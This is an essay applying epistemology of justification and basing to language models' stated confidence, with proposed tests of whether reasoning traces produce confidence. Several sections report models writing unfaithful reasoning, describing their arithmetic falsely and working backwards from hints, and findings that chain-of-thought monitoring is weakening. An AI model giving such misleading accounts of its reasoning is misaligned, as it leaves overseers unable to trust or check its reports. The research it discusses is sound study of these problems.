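Adding one true sentence to the chatbot's instructions would fix this: "At strength 9, your river answers are right nine times in ten." The chatbot would then have evidence for its 0.9, though it would be no more accurate than before. Feldman and Conee describe a similar change in Bob, who has read a forecast of a hot day, then goes outside and feels the heat. A fact about the world becomes part of his evidence, and his belief that the day is hot is better justified.

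An outsider who has kept a record, like Halim's neighbour, doesn't need the missing sentence. BonJour accepts that someone who knew Norman's record could use him as an instrument. A developer who has tested the chatbot's river answers can use it in the same way.

Deployed chatbots may be more like Maud than Norman, because their training text probably includes many reports that chatbots are overconfident. Those reports give them a reason to doubt a high confidence estimate unless they also have evidence about their own record.

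### The deceived twin

Norman and Truetemp are meant to show that reliability is not enough for justification. The new evil demon problem, which Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer first published in 1983, is meant to show that it isn't required. In the version Graham gives in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, an ordinary woman walks around a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Her psychological duplicate, Vicki, floats in a vat while a computer feeds her the same experiences. Vicki can't detect the deception, and nearly everything she believes about her surroundings is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* sets out the argument in three steps:

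1. The deceived twin's beliefs are no less justified than ours.
2. The processes that produce them are wholly unreliable.
3. So a belief can be justified even if an unreliable process produced it.

Suppose both women are 0.95 confident that there is a dog ahead. Such claims are true 95% of the time in the park and almost never in the vat. Vicki, in the vat, is therefore very badly calibrated, but an internalist will say that her confidence is exactly as justified as her twin's.

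This experiment can't be run on people, but anyone can run it on language models. An experimenter gives two copies of a model the same question and the same search results, word for word, and fixes the randomness in sampling so that both copies compute the same thing. One copy's pages come from honest websites. An attacker wrote the other copy's pages to mislead, and in that setting such pages are false 95% of the time. Because both copies compute the same thing, the attacked copy makes no reasoning mistake that the other avoids.

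Reliabilists have tried measuring Vicki's reliability somewhere other than the vat. Goldman proposed "normal worlds", in which our general beliefs about the actual world are true, but gave this up two years later. It was unclear which beliefs counted and whose they were, and the proposal implied that the clairvoyant aliens' beliefs were unjustified. Ernest Sosa measures reliability in the world of whoever is speaking. The aliens can then truly call their own beliefs justified, but Graham objects that it would be false for us to say so.

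Denying the first premise seems to be the better reply. On this view, Vicki is rational and blameless but not justified, because justification is supposed to be a good route to the truth and she isn't on one. But a brainwashed person may be blameless too, and Vicki seems to be doing better than that. Lyons partly answers this objection. He credits Vicki with conditionally reliable inferences, meaning that they would lead mostly to true conclusions if their premises were true.

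This answer works better for the attacked model than for Vicki. The model's pages serve as premises, so we can say that it reasoned well from bad premises. But Vicki's belief that there is a dog ahead has no premises, since she just seems to see a dog. Even for the model, the answer only partly explains the internalist's intuition that the twins are equally justified.

### What counts as the system's own access

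The river database left a trace inside the chatbot, but that doesn't make the trace accessible to the chatbot as a reason. People also lack access to many facts about their own bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of blood pH, which epistemologists count as external because people can't discover it by introspection. For a language model, "accessible" can mean at least three things.

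**Written** information is in the text the model is working from, such as the user's question, a retrieved web page, or its own reasoning trace.

Information is **retrievable** if it is stored in the network and the model can use it in answering or state it when asked, without anyone reading its activations.

Information is **decodable** when outside researchers can read it from the model's activations, for example with a probe, but the model can neither state it nor use it to set its confidence.

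Written information is the strongest candidate to count as the system's own, because the model can use it at every later step. It is also the closest thing a model has to evidence in plain view. This availability does not establish that the reasons in a trace produced the model's confidence.

Retrievable information should count as evidence as well. If it didn't, people would have almost no evidence for anything they weren't currently thinking about. Feldman and Conee allow stored memories to justify beliefs, but they distinguish having stored evidence from being able to get new evidence. In an example of Goldman's, a train passenger who is awake but hasn't opened his eyes could easily see the landscape, but he doesn't yet have evidence about it. Similarly, a model with a search tool doesn't have the evidence on a web page until it fetches the page.

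Internalists have to decide how easily a model must be able to retrieve information for it to count as evidence. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, the philosopher Kevin McCain counts a person's memories as evidence only if they are available to that person. Feldman and Conee mention the possibility that evidence justifies less if it is harder to reach. That seems sensible for models, which may produce a fact in response to one wording and not another. Information has a good claim to count if the model produces it after an ordinary request to check its answer, but not if eliciting it takes ten thousand specially designed prompts.

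Information should not count as one of a system's reasons merely because a probe can decode it, even if internalism is defined by what is in the mind rather than by access. Feldman and Conee's treatment of an example by Sosa supports this. When you see a white triangle on a black background, your experience justifies you in believing that you are seeing a triangle. If the figure has 23 sides, your experience doesn't justify you in believing that it has 23, although all 23 are in your visual field. Feldman and Conee explain this by saying that you don't recognise the figure as 23-sided, or haven't learned how such figures look. A signal that only a probe can pick out is much like the 23 sides, in that it is present but not recognised.

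This helps with the Treaty of Tordesillas example, where the model states 90% confidence in a date although its recall signal is weak. The signal counts against the 90% if the model can retrieve it, since weak recall is a reason for less confidence, but not if only a probe can read it. To be justified in exactly 58%, the success rate for weakly recalled dates, the model would also need some information about that rate, because the signal alone doesn't provide it.

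The boundary between retrievable and decodable information can be hard to find. Miao and Ungar's result suggests that the usual question about confidence does not elicit some useful information inside the model, but a different question might. Developers can also move the boundary by training a model to use a signal it previously could not.

### Facts without sources

Goldman raised the problem of forgotten evidence in 1999. In his example, Sally once read in the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her. She still believes it but has forgotten where she read it, and Goldman thinks her belief is still justified. An internalist then has to explain what justifies the belief if her evidence is gone.

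Feldman and Conee offer two answers. Her recollection may be vivid and come with a feeling of confidence, which is itself some evidence. She probably also has background evidence, such as that people often call vegetables healthy and that her memory is good for this sort of thing. If she had no such background evidence and no reason to trust her memory, they doubt her belief would be justified.

Goldman then changes only the source, to the *National Inquirer*, which he takes to be unreliable. Sally has forgotten this source too. Goldman says that her belief is now unjustified. Feldman and Conee say that it is justified but isn't knowledge, because she is right only by accident. They add a second belief, that peas are healthy, which came from the *Times*. From Sally's current perspective, the two beliefs are on a par, and it would be unreasonable for her to give up one and keep the other.

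Strangely, this implies that forgetting a bad source can improve a belief's standing, since Sally's belief was unjustified while she remembered the *Inquirer*. Feldman and Conee accept a version of this. They say she lost a defeater when she forgot the source.

Language models are normally in a situation like Sally's, though a less tidy one. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the weights can retain a fact without any record of its source. Suppose a model recalls 100 dates equally firmly, 90 correct ones from careful histories and 10 wrong ones from careless websites. If the model can't tell which are which, the internalist recommends the same confidence in all of them, and 0.9 would be right if the model had evidence of the overall accuracy rate. A reliabilist who looks at the original sources would judge the two groups differently, but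 it is hard to see how the model could use that verdict when it can't tell the groups apart.

Internalism also has a problem here, because Sally has decades of evidence about her own memory and a model may have nothing comparable. A model's training text may contain a lot about language models, but its writers had not seen the finished model, so they could only describe others. By Feldman and Conee's standard, a model with no other reason to trust its recall may not be justified in relying on it. A developer can supply a reason by telling the model how accurate its recall has been. Training can also teach the model to predict its own accuracy, but Yax and colleagues found that this works less well on unfamiliar questions.

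### Where the reasons stop

Telling a model how accurate it has been raises the question of why it should believe the report. Suppose a model is 0.9 confident in a date because it recalls the date firmly. On the access view, it needs a reason to think that firm recall is right about 90% of the time. If its instructions give that figure, it needs a reason to trust the instructions, and then a reason to trust that reason.

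Philosophers have given three main answers to this regress. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without support from further beliefs. Coherentists hold that beliefs can justify one another by fitting together, and infinitists accept that the chain of reasons has no end. BonJour was a coherentist when he wrote about Norman in his 1985 book, but he later adopted a form of foundationalism. Coherence seems a weak test for a language model, which can easily produce falsehoods that support one another.

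The model can't escape the regress by checking its own record either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right. After many such checks, she decides that the gauge is reliable. A model makes the same mistake if it marks its old answers using the memory that produced them.

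Evidentialists can stop the regress earlier. William Alston argued that the reasons for requiring people to have access to their evidence also support requiring them to know what that evidence justifies, which few people could do. Feldman and Conee agree that this further requirement is implausible and reject it. The woodpecker expert needs to know what woodpeckers look like but doesn't need a theory of justification. For very simple steps, such as inferring "it is raining" from "it is raining and cold", they think an internalist can say that no extra information is needed.

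This also helps answer the charge that internalism asks too much of simple believers. Small children know that there is a dog in the room without having any view about whether sight is reliable. Hauptli quotes Robert Fogelin's example of knowing where one's legs are without looking. Most people have never heard of the sense that makes this possible, but they aren't irrational to rely on it. If Norman is unjustified because he can't defend his source, these people seem to be unjustified too. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, similarly objects that BonJour's arguments depend on a highly questionable idea of epistemic responsibility.

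An evidentialist can separate these cases because the child has a visual experience and the person with the legs has a bodily one, while Norman has only the belief itself. That is a good reason to prefer evidentialism to the access view. How evidentialism applies to a simple image classifier that reports a 0.9 chance of a tumour is less clear. The classifier's confidence might be justified if a scan can be evidence for such a program. Otherwise, its 0.9 is more like a thermometer reading, and only the confidence of a doctor who uses it can be justified or unjustified.

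### How strongly evidence supports a claim

According to evidentialism, confidence should fit the evidence, but the theory doesn't specify what makes 0.9 the right fit rather than 0.5. McCain suggests that a claim fits if it is the best explanation of the evidence or follows from that explanation. This helps identify which claim to believe, but it doesn't provide a numerical level of confidence.

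Bayesians, who treat rational confidence as obeying the laws of probability, have a rule for getting one. When you learn E, your new confidence in X should be

P(X | E) = P(E | X) × P(X) / [P(E | X) × P(X) + P(E | not X) × P(not X)].

Suppose a model reads a web page that asserts X. It takes the chance of finding such a page to be 0.8 if X is true and 0.1 if X is false. If its confidence in X before reading the page, its prior, was 0.5, its confidence should now be 0.4/0.45, or about 0.89. If its prior was 0.1, its confidence should now be 0.08/0.17, or about 0.47. The same page supports very different levels of confidence, depending on the prior. The prior may reflect earlier evidence, but updating on that evidence required a prior too. The laws of probability don't determine which prior to start with, and this is called the problem of the priors.

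Some philosophers hold that each body of evidence allows only one right answer, a thesis that *Impermissive Bayesianism* calls Evidential Uniqueness. Others accept any starting point that obeys the laws of probability. Comesaña rejects the second view because it would let any reaction to the evidence count as rational.

Tang takes the numbers from real frequencies, which would settle the matter, but Comesaña argues that this gives the wrong answers. In some possible world, evolution might push bird species towards having a variety of colours, so that each black raven makes it less likely that all ravens are black. Someone who didn't know this would still be irrational if each black raven they saw made them more doubtful that all ravens are black. We have to learn frequencies, like other facts about the world, before we can reasonably match our confidence to them.

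Comesaña's own answer is an "evidential probability", a measure of how strongly any evidence supports any claim, regardless of what the world is like. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried and failed to define such a measure from the form of sentences alone. Comesaña replies that this shows only that the measure can't be defined that way. He also admits to a worry about circularity, since this probability just encodes which levels of confidence are justified. Evidentialists need such a measure, but his answer doesn't explain how to calculate it.

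A language model's priors come from its training. Before it reads the page, it already gives X some probability because of text it can no longer cite, which is Sally's problem again. Before training, its probabilities came from random weights, which nobody would defend as a rational starting point. An internalist therefore needs a standard for judging whether training has given the model good priors. The obvious standard is whether they lead to accurate confidence, which is a reliabilist standard. Beddor argues that reliabilism can help solve this problem.

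## Basing: whether the stated reasons produced the confidence

Like Halim, someone can have good evidence for a confidence but hold it for another reason. Suppose two detectives, Ines and Tom, separately investigate the theft of a necklace. The only suspects are the gardener and the butler. Both detectives have the same file, which contains fingerprints, a witness statement and a false alibi, and supports a confidence of 0.9 that the gardener did it. Ines works through the file and becomes 0.9 confident that it was the gardener. Tom reads it too but can't decide what it supports, so he tosses a coin, with heads meaning 0.9 for the gardener and tails meaning 0.9 for the butler. The coin lands heads, so he also becomes 0.9 confident that it was the gardener.

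Both detectives have propositional justification, because the file supports 0.9 confidence, but only Ines has doxastic justification. Internalists and reliabilists can agree about this case. An internalist can object that the file played no part in Tom's confidence, and a reliabilist that flipping a coin between two suspects gives Tom 0.9 confidence in claims that are true only half the time.

Their boss asks each of them to justify the conclusion in writing. Tom goes back to the file and lists the fingerprints, the witness and the alibi, and his report matches Ines's word for word. The boss can check that the reasons are good, but can't tell from the reports which detective tossed a coin. Anyone who reads a language model's reasoning trace is in a similar position, since models have learned from human writing what a good case for an answer looks like.

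### When a reason is the basis

Philosophers call the relation between Ines's confidence and the file the basing relation. They usually analyse it causally, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* explains. On this analysis, a belief is based on a reason if the reason produced the belief or now sustains it, so the basis of a belief can change. If Tom later stopped trusting coins but stayed confident because of the fingerprints, his confidence would from then on be based on the file.

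Not every cause of a belief is a reason for it. In an example by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, you suddenly see Sylvia, get flustered and spill hot tea on your leg. Your belief that you see Sylvia helps cause your belief that your leg hurts, but it isn't your reason for believing that. Kevin McCain excludes such cases by counting only direct causes. On his account, roughly, X causes Y if intervening to change X would change Y in a regular way. He also requires that the reasons together be enough to sustain the belief without its other direct causes.

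Requiring a direct cause has an odd consequence for long arguments. Suppose Sally infers a second claim from a first, then a third from the second. Her belief in the third claim depends on the first but isn't based on it, because the first is not a direct cause. This may matter less for language models. When a model writes its final number, it can draw directly on every earlier word of its trace, so even the first step could be a direct cause.

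On counterfactual accounts, what a belief is based on also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. Their main motivation is a case by Keith Lehrer, in which a lawyer finds a complicated but sound argument that his client is innocent of the last of eight murders. The argument doesn't convince him, because he badly wants to believe that the killer of all eight has been caught. He believes in the client's innocence only because of his faith in fortune-telling cards. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Marshall Swain tried to accommodate this by allowing a belief to be based on a reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent.

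Goldman thought that a lawyer who believes only because of the cards isn't justified, and Tom's case supports Goldman. Suppose Tom would have followed the file if he hadn't had a coin. Swain's account then seems to make the file a basis of his confidence, which removes the difference between Tom and Ines.

*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes a simpler dispositional account, in which a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. Ines would become less confident if the laboratory admitted that it had mixed up the fingerprints, but Tom wouldn't, as long as he trusted the coin.

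This suggests testing a reason by removing it and checking whether confidence changes, but the test can miss reasons that back each other up. If the file also contained two clear videos of the theft, Ines could lose either one and stay about as confident, even though she relied on both. Unchanged confidence therefore doesn't prove that the removed reason had no effect.

On other accounts that Bondy lists, the basis of a belief depends on what seems to the person to be a good reason, or on what the person would say in defence of the belief. These accounts would make basing easy to check in a language model, since a trace often is such a defence. But they would also let Tom make the file his basis by writing a report about it.

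### Good reasons and real reasons

Whether the reasons in a report support a confidence, and whether they produced it, are independent questions. Together they give four combinations:

| | The reasons support 0.9 | The reasons do not support 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| **They produced the confidence** | Ines relies on the file and cites it | A detective relies on the gardener's shifty look and cites it |
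| **They did not produce it** | Tom relies on a coin and cites the file | A detective relies on a coin and cites the gardener's shifty look |

The upper and lower rows differ in trace faithfulness. A faithful trace does not guarantee justified confidence, because a detective who truthfully cites a shifty look is accurately reporting a bad reason. An attentive boss will reject both reports that mention the shifty look, without needing to know which is sincere. Tom's is the only faulty report that looks fine, so an experiment is needed to detect its fault.

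The same combinations can occur when a model solves a maths problem, checks the result by a second method and states 90% confidence. If 90% of answers that pass such a check are right, the check supports that confidence. But the model may state 90% for every maths problem, whether or not it checks the result.

A habit like that also differs from a bad reason. *Epistemic Reasons II* compares Bobby, who expects to see an old friend because of a message in a fortune cookie, with Jessie, whose brain lesion makes beliefs pop into her head. The lesion explains Jessie's beliefs, but it isn't her reason for them. A model that gives 90% confidence only because training made that number common is more like Jessie than Bobby.

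### What happens when researchers edit the trace

Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models' written reasoning is sometimes unfaithful to the process behind the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) investigated how often this happens and on what kinds of question. They collected 100 reasoning traces from a 175-billion-parameter chat model for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards.

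In one test, researchers cut off each reasoning trace after every sentence, asked the model for an immediate answer, and compared it with the answer after the full trace. In another, they had a second model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the first model continue. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those owners had at least four. The original trace multiplied the two figures to get the correct answer, 7.2%. Changing the 24% to 20% led the model to calculate 6%, which wasn't among the options, and it chose 4.67% instead of the correct answer.

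Lanham and colleagues summarized each test as a score that is 0 if the answer never changes, wherever the cut or the mistake comes, and rises the more often it does change. These are four of the eight sets:

| Questions | Right without trace | Right with trace | Score, cut short | Score, mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
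| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Having the reasoning trace changed the final answer more than 60% of the time in algebra but less than 10% of the time in school science. Its effect on accuracy was a poor predictor of how often it changed the answer. In logic, for example, the traces often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy.

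A low score is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it may seem. A model that gets 96% of school science questions right without writing out its reasoning probably knows most of the answers already. But the reasons it writes down may be good ones that would have led it to the same answers on their own. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful.

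They also tested two ways a trace could help other than through its content. Replacing the trace with rows of dots gave the model as much text to process before answering but didn't improve accuracy. Rewording the trace left accuracy about the same, so the benefit didn't seem to come from information hidden in the choice of words. Larger and more capable models wrote less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

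The form of the reasoning matters too. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compared ordinary reasoning traces with ones that split a question into smaller questions. Corrupting the reasoning changed models' answers much more often when the question had been split, which suggests that the models relied more on that reasoning.

### What happens inside the model

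Editing a model's reasoning trace can show that the trace affected the answer, but when it didn't, the edits can't show what the model did instead. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied the internal process directly by tracing how groups of features inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku led to particular outputs.

When the model added 36 and 59, one path in the network estimated the sum while a parallel path computed the last digit exactly. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing the sums. The model gave its explanation after the answer, so it wasn't a trace in the sense of text written while reaching the answer. It still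 shows that a model can get the right answer, even by a reliable method, and describe that method falsely.

A model's written working can also be a false account of how it reached its answer. For a problem that involved the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step the model described, the square root of 64. But they found no sign of the calculation the model claimed to have done for the cosine of a large number. When they supplied a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards, looking for steps that would lead to it. As in Tom's report, each step in such a trace may look reasonable even though the conclusion came first.

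Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of what the network computes, so the model could have done a calculation that the method missed. The positive findings, such as the two paths in addition, are therefore more secure than the failure to find a calculation of the cosine. Understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words also took a few hours of human effort.

Newer models can do more reasoning without writing anything down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without a trace when their base versions have lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better. Some changes to the architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase a model's control over what its trace contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how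 well people can monitor a model through its trace, but expects such monitoring to become harder as models improve. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gives further evidence of the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening in the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of frontier models.

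This fits the older finding that larger models wrote less faithful reasoning. If a model can reach an answer without its trace, the answer depends less on the trace. The newer finding also limits what the test with rows of dots shows about current models, since they may use the extra processing even though a 2023 model did not.

### A second model that reads only the trace

These experiments all concern what produced an answer, but the confidence attached to it may have a different source. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, studied whether a model can read an internal signal of uncertainty or first has to try out possible answers in writing.

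Podolak and Verma gave DeepSeek R1-32B, an open reasoning model, 270 questions on facts and mathematics. They controlled how long it reasoned by cutting the trace off at a set length, or by adding the word "Wait" when it would have stopped early. The model then gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%. They measured how well this confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 0.5 being chance.

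The ranking score rose from 0.56 without reasoning to 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Better answers alone don't explain the higher score, because on questions of fact, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised it from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy hardly changed (51% to 53%).

Podolak and Verma then gave the trace alone to GPT-4o-mini, had it predict DeepSeek's answer, and used the spread of its predictions as a measure of uncertainty. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, this measure scored 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. They conclude that nearly all the information behind the confidence is in the trace, and that the model has no internal signal of uncertainty that it can access directly.

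The first half of this conclusion is partly right. The trace contains enough information for a reader to rank the answers about as well as DeepSeek does, so it contains a possible ground for DeepSeek's confidence. But that doesn't show whether DeepSeek's confidence rests on that ground. Similarly, a colleague who read the file could arrive at 0.9 for the gardener, just as Tom did, and we still wouldn't know whether the coin produced Tom's confidence.

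The two rankings also differ considerably, with a correlation of only 0.57, so they share about a third of their variation. Two measures can be equally good at detecting errors but detect different ones. The second model may also have used its own knowledge of the subject to recognize that a trace was going wrong.

The experiment on length is better evidence of basing, because Podolak and Verma changed the trace and the confidence improved. But longer reasoning adds both text and computation, and either could have caused the improvement. An experiment that replaced the trace with rows of dots and measured confidence instead of accuracy would help to separate the two effects.

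They go too far in denying that there is an internal signal. A model whose stated confidence is nearly useless without reasoning may still have such a signal that it doesn't report when asked. Yax and colleagues trained models to predict their own accuracy without reasoning, which would have been impossible if the models' activations held no information about it.

The ranking score doesn't measure calibration either. At 100 to 500 tokens, DeepSeek's average confidence was about 95% for right answers and 80% for wrong ones. Its overall average was roughly 89%, but only 63% of its answers were right, so it was overconfident by about 26 percentage points. If the model did base its confidence on the alternatives in its trace, it gave them far too little weight.

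### A test of the reasons for a confidence

Faithfulness tests should therefore ask more than whether a trace influenced the answer. To find out whether the reasons in a trace justify the confidence, we have to change one of those reasons and see whether the confidence moves by the right amount. Tests like Lanham's can be adapted for this:

1. Collect traces that contain a reason for the model's confidence, on questions with known answers.
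2. Make several versions of each trace in which that reason is missing or reversed, but leave the question and the final answer alone.
3. Show the model each version and ask how confident it is in the same answer. Repeat this several times and take the average.
4. Use the model's unedited traces on questions of similar difficulty to find out how often its answers are right when the trace contains a reason like the edited one.
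5. Compare how far the confidence moved with how far the share of right answers says it should have moved.

If x_0 is the confidence after the original trace and x_k the confidence after version k, while f_0 and f_k are the corresponding shares of right answers, the average error over K versions is

E = (1/K) × Σ_k |(x_k − x_0) − (f_k − f_0)|.

Take the maths answer that survived a second check. Suppose such answers are right 90% of the time, answers without a second check 75% of the time, and answers that the second check contradicts 40% of the time. Three models might respond to the edits like this:

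| Version of the trace | Share right | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: the check agrees | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Check deleted | 75% | 75% | 90% | 88% |
| Check disagrees | 40% | 40% | 90% | 80% |

Model A's error is 0. Model B ignores the check, and its error is (0.15 + 0.50)/2 = 0.325. Model C shows why the test should measure how much the check affects the confidence. It would pass a test for any effect at all, but its error is 0.265, not much better than B's.

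The formula compares changes, so that general overconfidence doesn't count as a failure of basing. A model that went from 95% to 80% and 45% would have an error of 0, because its confidence changes by the right amounts. It is too confident by 5 points throughout, which an ordinary calibration test would detect.

Comparing the change in confidence with the change an edit should cause also makes the test fairer on easy questions. If a model gets 96% of school science questions right with or without a reasoning trace, deleting the trace should barely affect its confidence, so stable confidence isn't a sign of unfaithfulness. It also isn't evidence that the confidence was based on the trace, since a model whose confidence didn't depend on the trace would give the same result. Testing for basing on such questions would require edits that should change confidence, such as removing two overlapping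 reasons at once.

Existing tests need some changes for this purpose. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts single steps of a trace to measure their influence, but uses only traces that end in a correct answer, to separate poor reasoning from failure at the task. A test of confidence should also include wrong answers, because unjustified confidence does harm when the answer is wrong. Lanham and colleagues let the model continue reasoning after an added mistake, but in a test of confidence the model should state its confidence immediately. Otherwise it might redo the check, find that the results agree after all, and return to 90% for a good reason.

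A stated reason can also change the model's confidence without being the basis for it. For example, the word "disagrees" might lower any number that comes after it, whatever the disagreement is about. To test for this, a control version of the trace could mention that teachers disagree about how to present the problem. If the confidence is based on the stated reasons, neither this change nor a rewording that keeps the meaning should affect it. Testing many different reasons also helps, because a reaction to a single word is unlikely to change the confidence by the right amount for each one.

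The shares of right answers are the most debatable part of the test because they depend on which questions count as similar, so the reference-class problem applies here too. An evidentialist will add that a model can't be blamed for missing the exact figure if it has no evidence of how dependable its checks are. Even then, it should become less confident when a check contradicts its answer, and Model B doesn't.

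The test changes only what the model has written, not the evidence in its input. It also uses the model's stated confidence without checking whether that matches its internal confidence.

### Reliable confidence with an unfaithful trace

A reliabilist can object that none of this is necessary. If a process produces well-calibrated confidence, in nearby cases as well as actual ones, the confidence is justified whatever the trace contains. If the model that adds 36 and 59 is 99% confident in 95, and sums computed by those two paths are right 99% of the time, its false explanation that it carried the 1 seems irrelevant. People are often in the same position. Nour could be right that her host is racist, and justified in believing it, even if she named the wrong cues when a friend asked her why.

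The objection is correct that a failed test shows only that the reasons in the trace are not what justifies the confidence, and that something else still might. But anyone who defends the confidence by Tang's condition then has to identify that other ground, and a good track record isn't enough to identify it.

Model B states 90% confidence whether or not the second check agrees with the first result. Suppose a developer tests it on 100 maths questions, and the two agree on 95 of them. On the figures above, the model gets 0.9 × 95 + 0.4 × 5 = 87.5 answers right on average, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated. Users then bring it harder problems, on which the second check disagrees with the first result half the time. The model still states 90%, but only 65% of its answers are right.

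The developer could have predicted this without any harder questions by editing the checks in the original traces and seeing that the model's confidence didn't change. The trace made it look as if the 90% depended on the check and would fall when a check failed. A reliabilist who counts the harder problems as nearby cases should want to know that this was false, because it means the process is unreliable.

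The addition example holds up better because the two paths are dependable, which researchers could confirm by testing many sums. Internalists will find it harder to accept. Researchers can see the paths with special tools, but the model apparently can't, so on the access view the paths can't be its reasons. Its reason might instead be general knowledge about its own arithmetic, such as that it rarely makes mistakes when adding two-digit numbers. If so, its confidence should respond to this knowledge, which a tester could check by writing a different success rate into the trace.

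When a model gives a confidence without reasons, there is nothing in the trace to edit. This will become more common if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

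## Responsiveness to evidence: a notion both sides can use

Even when a model writes down no reasons, testers can change the evidence they give it and watch its confidence. A confidence is responsive if it behaves like this:

- It rises when the evidence for the claim gets stronger, and falls when that evidence gets weaker.
- It falls when a defeater appears.
- It stays put when a change has no bearing on the claim.

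Suppose a model reads a patient's file that includes a biopsy result and is 0.95 confident in a diagnosis. If that confidence is responsive to evidence, it will drop if we remove the result or add a note that the laboratory mixed up its samples, but it won't change if we only reword the file. A stricter version also requires confidence to change by as much as the chance of being right does, as in the test of the reasons in a trace.

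Aafira and Halim can have identical records but would respond differently to a storm warning. Aafira would become less confident of a sunny day, while Halim would stay at 0.9 because he would still like the sun.

### Why the test doesn't need a theory of justification

Suppose the model is 0.95 confident both with the biopsy and without it. An evidentialist will say that the two files don't support the diagnosis equally, so 0.95 fits at most one of them. A reliabilist will say that such diagnoses are right more often with a biopsy than without, so 0.95 matches at most one of the two frequencies. Both conclude that something is wrong without having to say which confidence is at fault. The evidentialist also avoids having to say exactly how strongly either file supports the diagnosis, which would raise the problem of the priors.

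The two sides can still disagree about some changes to the evidence. For example, adding an attacker's convincing web page supports a claim from the model's perspective without making it more likely to be true. A neutral test should therefore use changes that affect support and frequency in the same direction, as removing a biopsy result does.

Responsiveness also isn't enough for justification on either view. A system's confidence can change by exactly the right amount in response to evidence while remaining 0.2 too high throughout, so we still need to check calibration.

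### Evidentialist reliabilism

Some philosophers have tried to combine the two views. Comesaña describes a theory on which S's belief in X is justified if and only if

1. S has evidence E,
2. the belief is based on E,
3. P(X | E) is at least r, where r is some threshold, and
4. S has no more inclusive evidence E′ for which P(X | E′) is below r.

The form is close to Tang's condition, with evidence in place of grounds. The fourth clause deals with defeaters. In Comesaña's example, you believe that Fred is older than nine because he has grey hair, but you also know that he has a condition that can turn hair grey early, so grey hair alone no longer justifies your belief. If you also know that Fred goes to college, your total evidence supports the belief again, and the belief is justified if you base it on all three facts.

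Thresholds can hide a lack of responsiveness. If the threshold r is 0.8 and new evidence lowers the probability of X from 0.95 to 0.85, an unchanged belief in X still passes. For degrees of confidence, we can drop the threshold and require confidence to match the probability, so in this case it should fall by 0.1.

Comesaña doubts that the combined theory is either reliabilist or evidentialist. Because P has to be an evidential probability, the theory can't give reliabilists the purely non-epistemic explanation of justification they had hoped for. It doesn't fit evidentialism neatly either, because some justified beliefs rest on no further evidence. For example, when you see a snowball in front of you, that fact is part of your evidence, and you don't infer it from anything else.

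### Beddor's theory and the view from the window

Beddor also combines the two traditions but keeps the reliabilist aim. On this theory, a confidence is justified if and only if it results from updating a justified prior in a permissible way. The standard for both the prior and the update is reliability, by which Beddor means average accuracy across relevantly similar situations.

Suppose it is raining in half of those situations, and you have been indoors all day. The average Brier penalty is lowest when confidence matches the share of situations in which the claim is true, so your most reliable prior for rain is 0.5, with an average penalty of 0.25. Beddor suggests that people's priors need only be as reliable as they can manage, even if they fall short of this ideal. This standard rules out the priors of Ira, who starts life certain that the moon is made of green cheese. His opinions obey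 the laws of probability but are very inaccurate in every situation like his own.

You now look out of the window, and it seems to be raining. Such appearances are right 90% of the time, whether they suggest rain or dry weather, so your confidence in rain should rise to 0.9. But if we scored 0.9 across all the situations, as we did the prior, its penalty would be 0.41, which makes it look worse than the prior of 0.5.

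Beddor therefore evaluates the updating process, meaning the whole policy of how to respond to whatever you might see. These are four possible policies:

| Policy | Confidence if it looks rainy | Confidence if it looks dry | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the window | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Trust the window completely | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Trust it to the right degree | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
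| Always know the truth | 1 or 0, as the facts require | 1 or 0, as the facts require | 0 |

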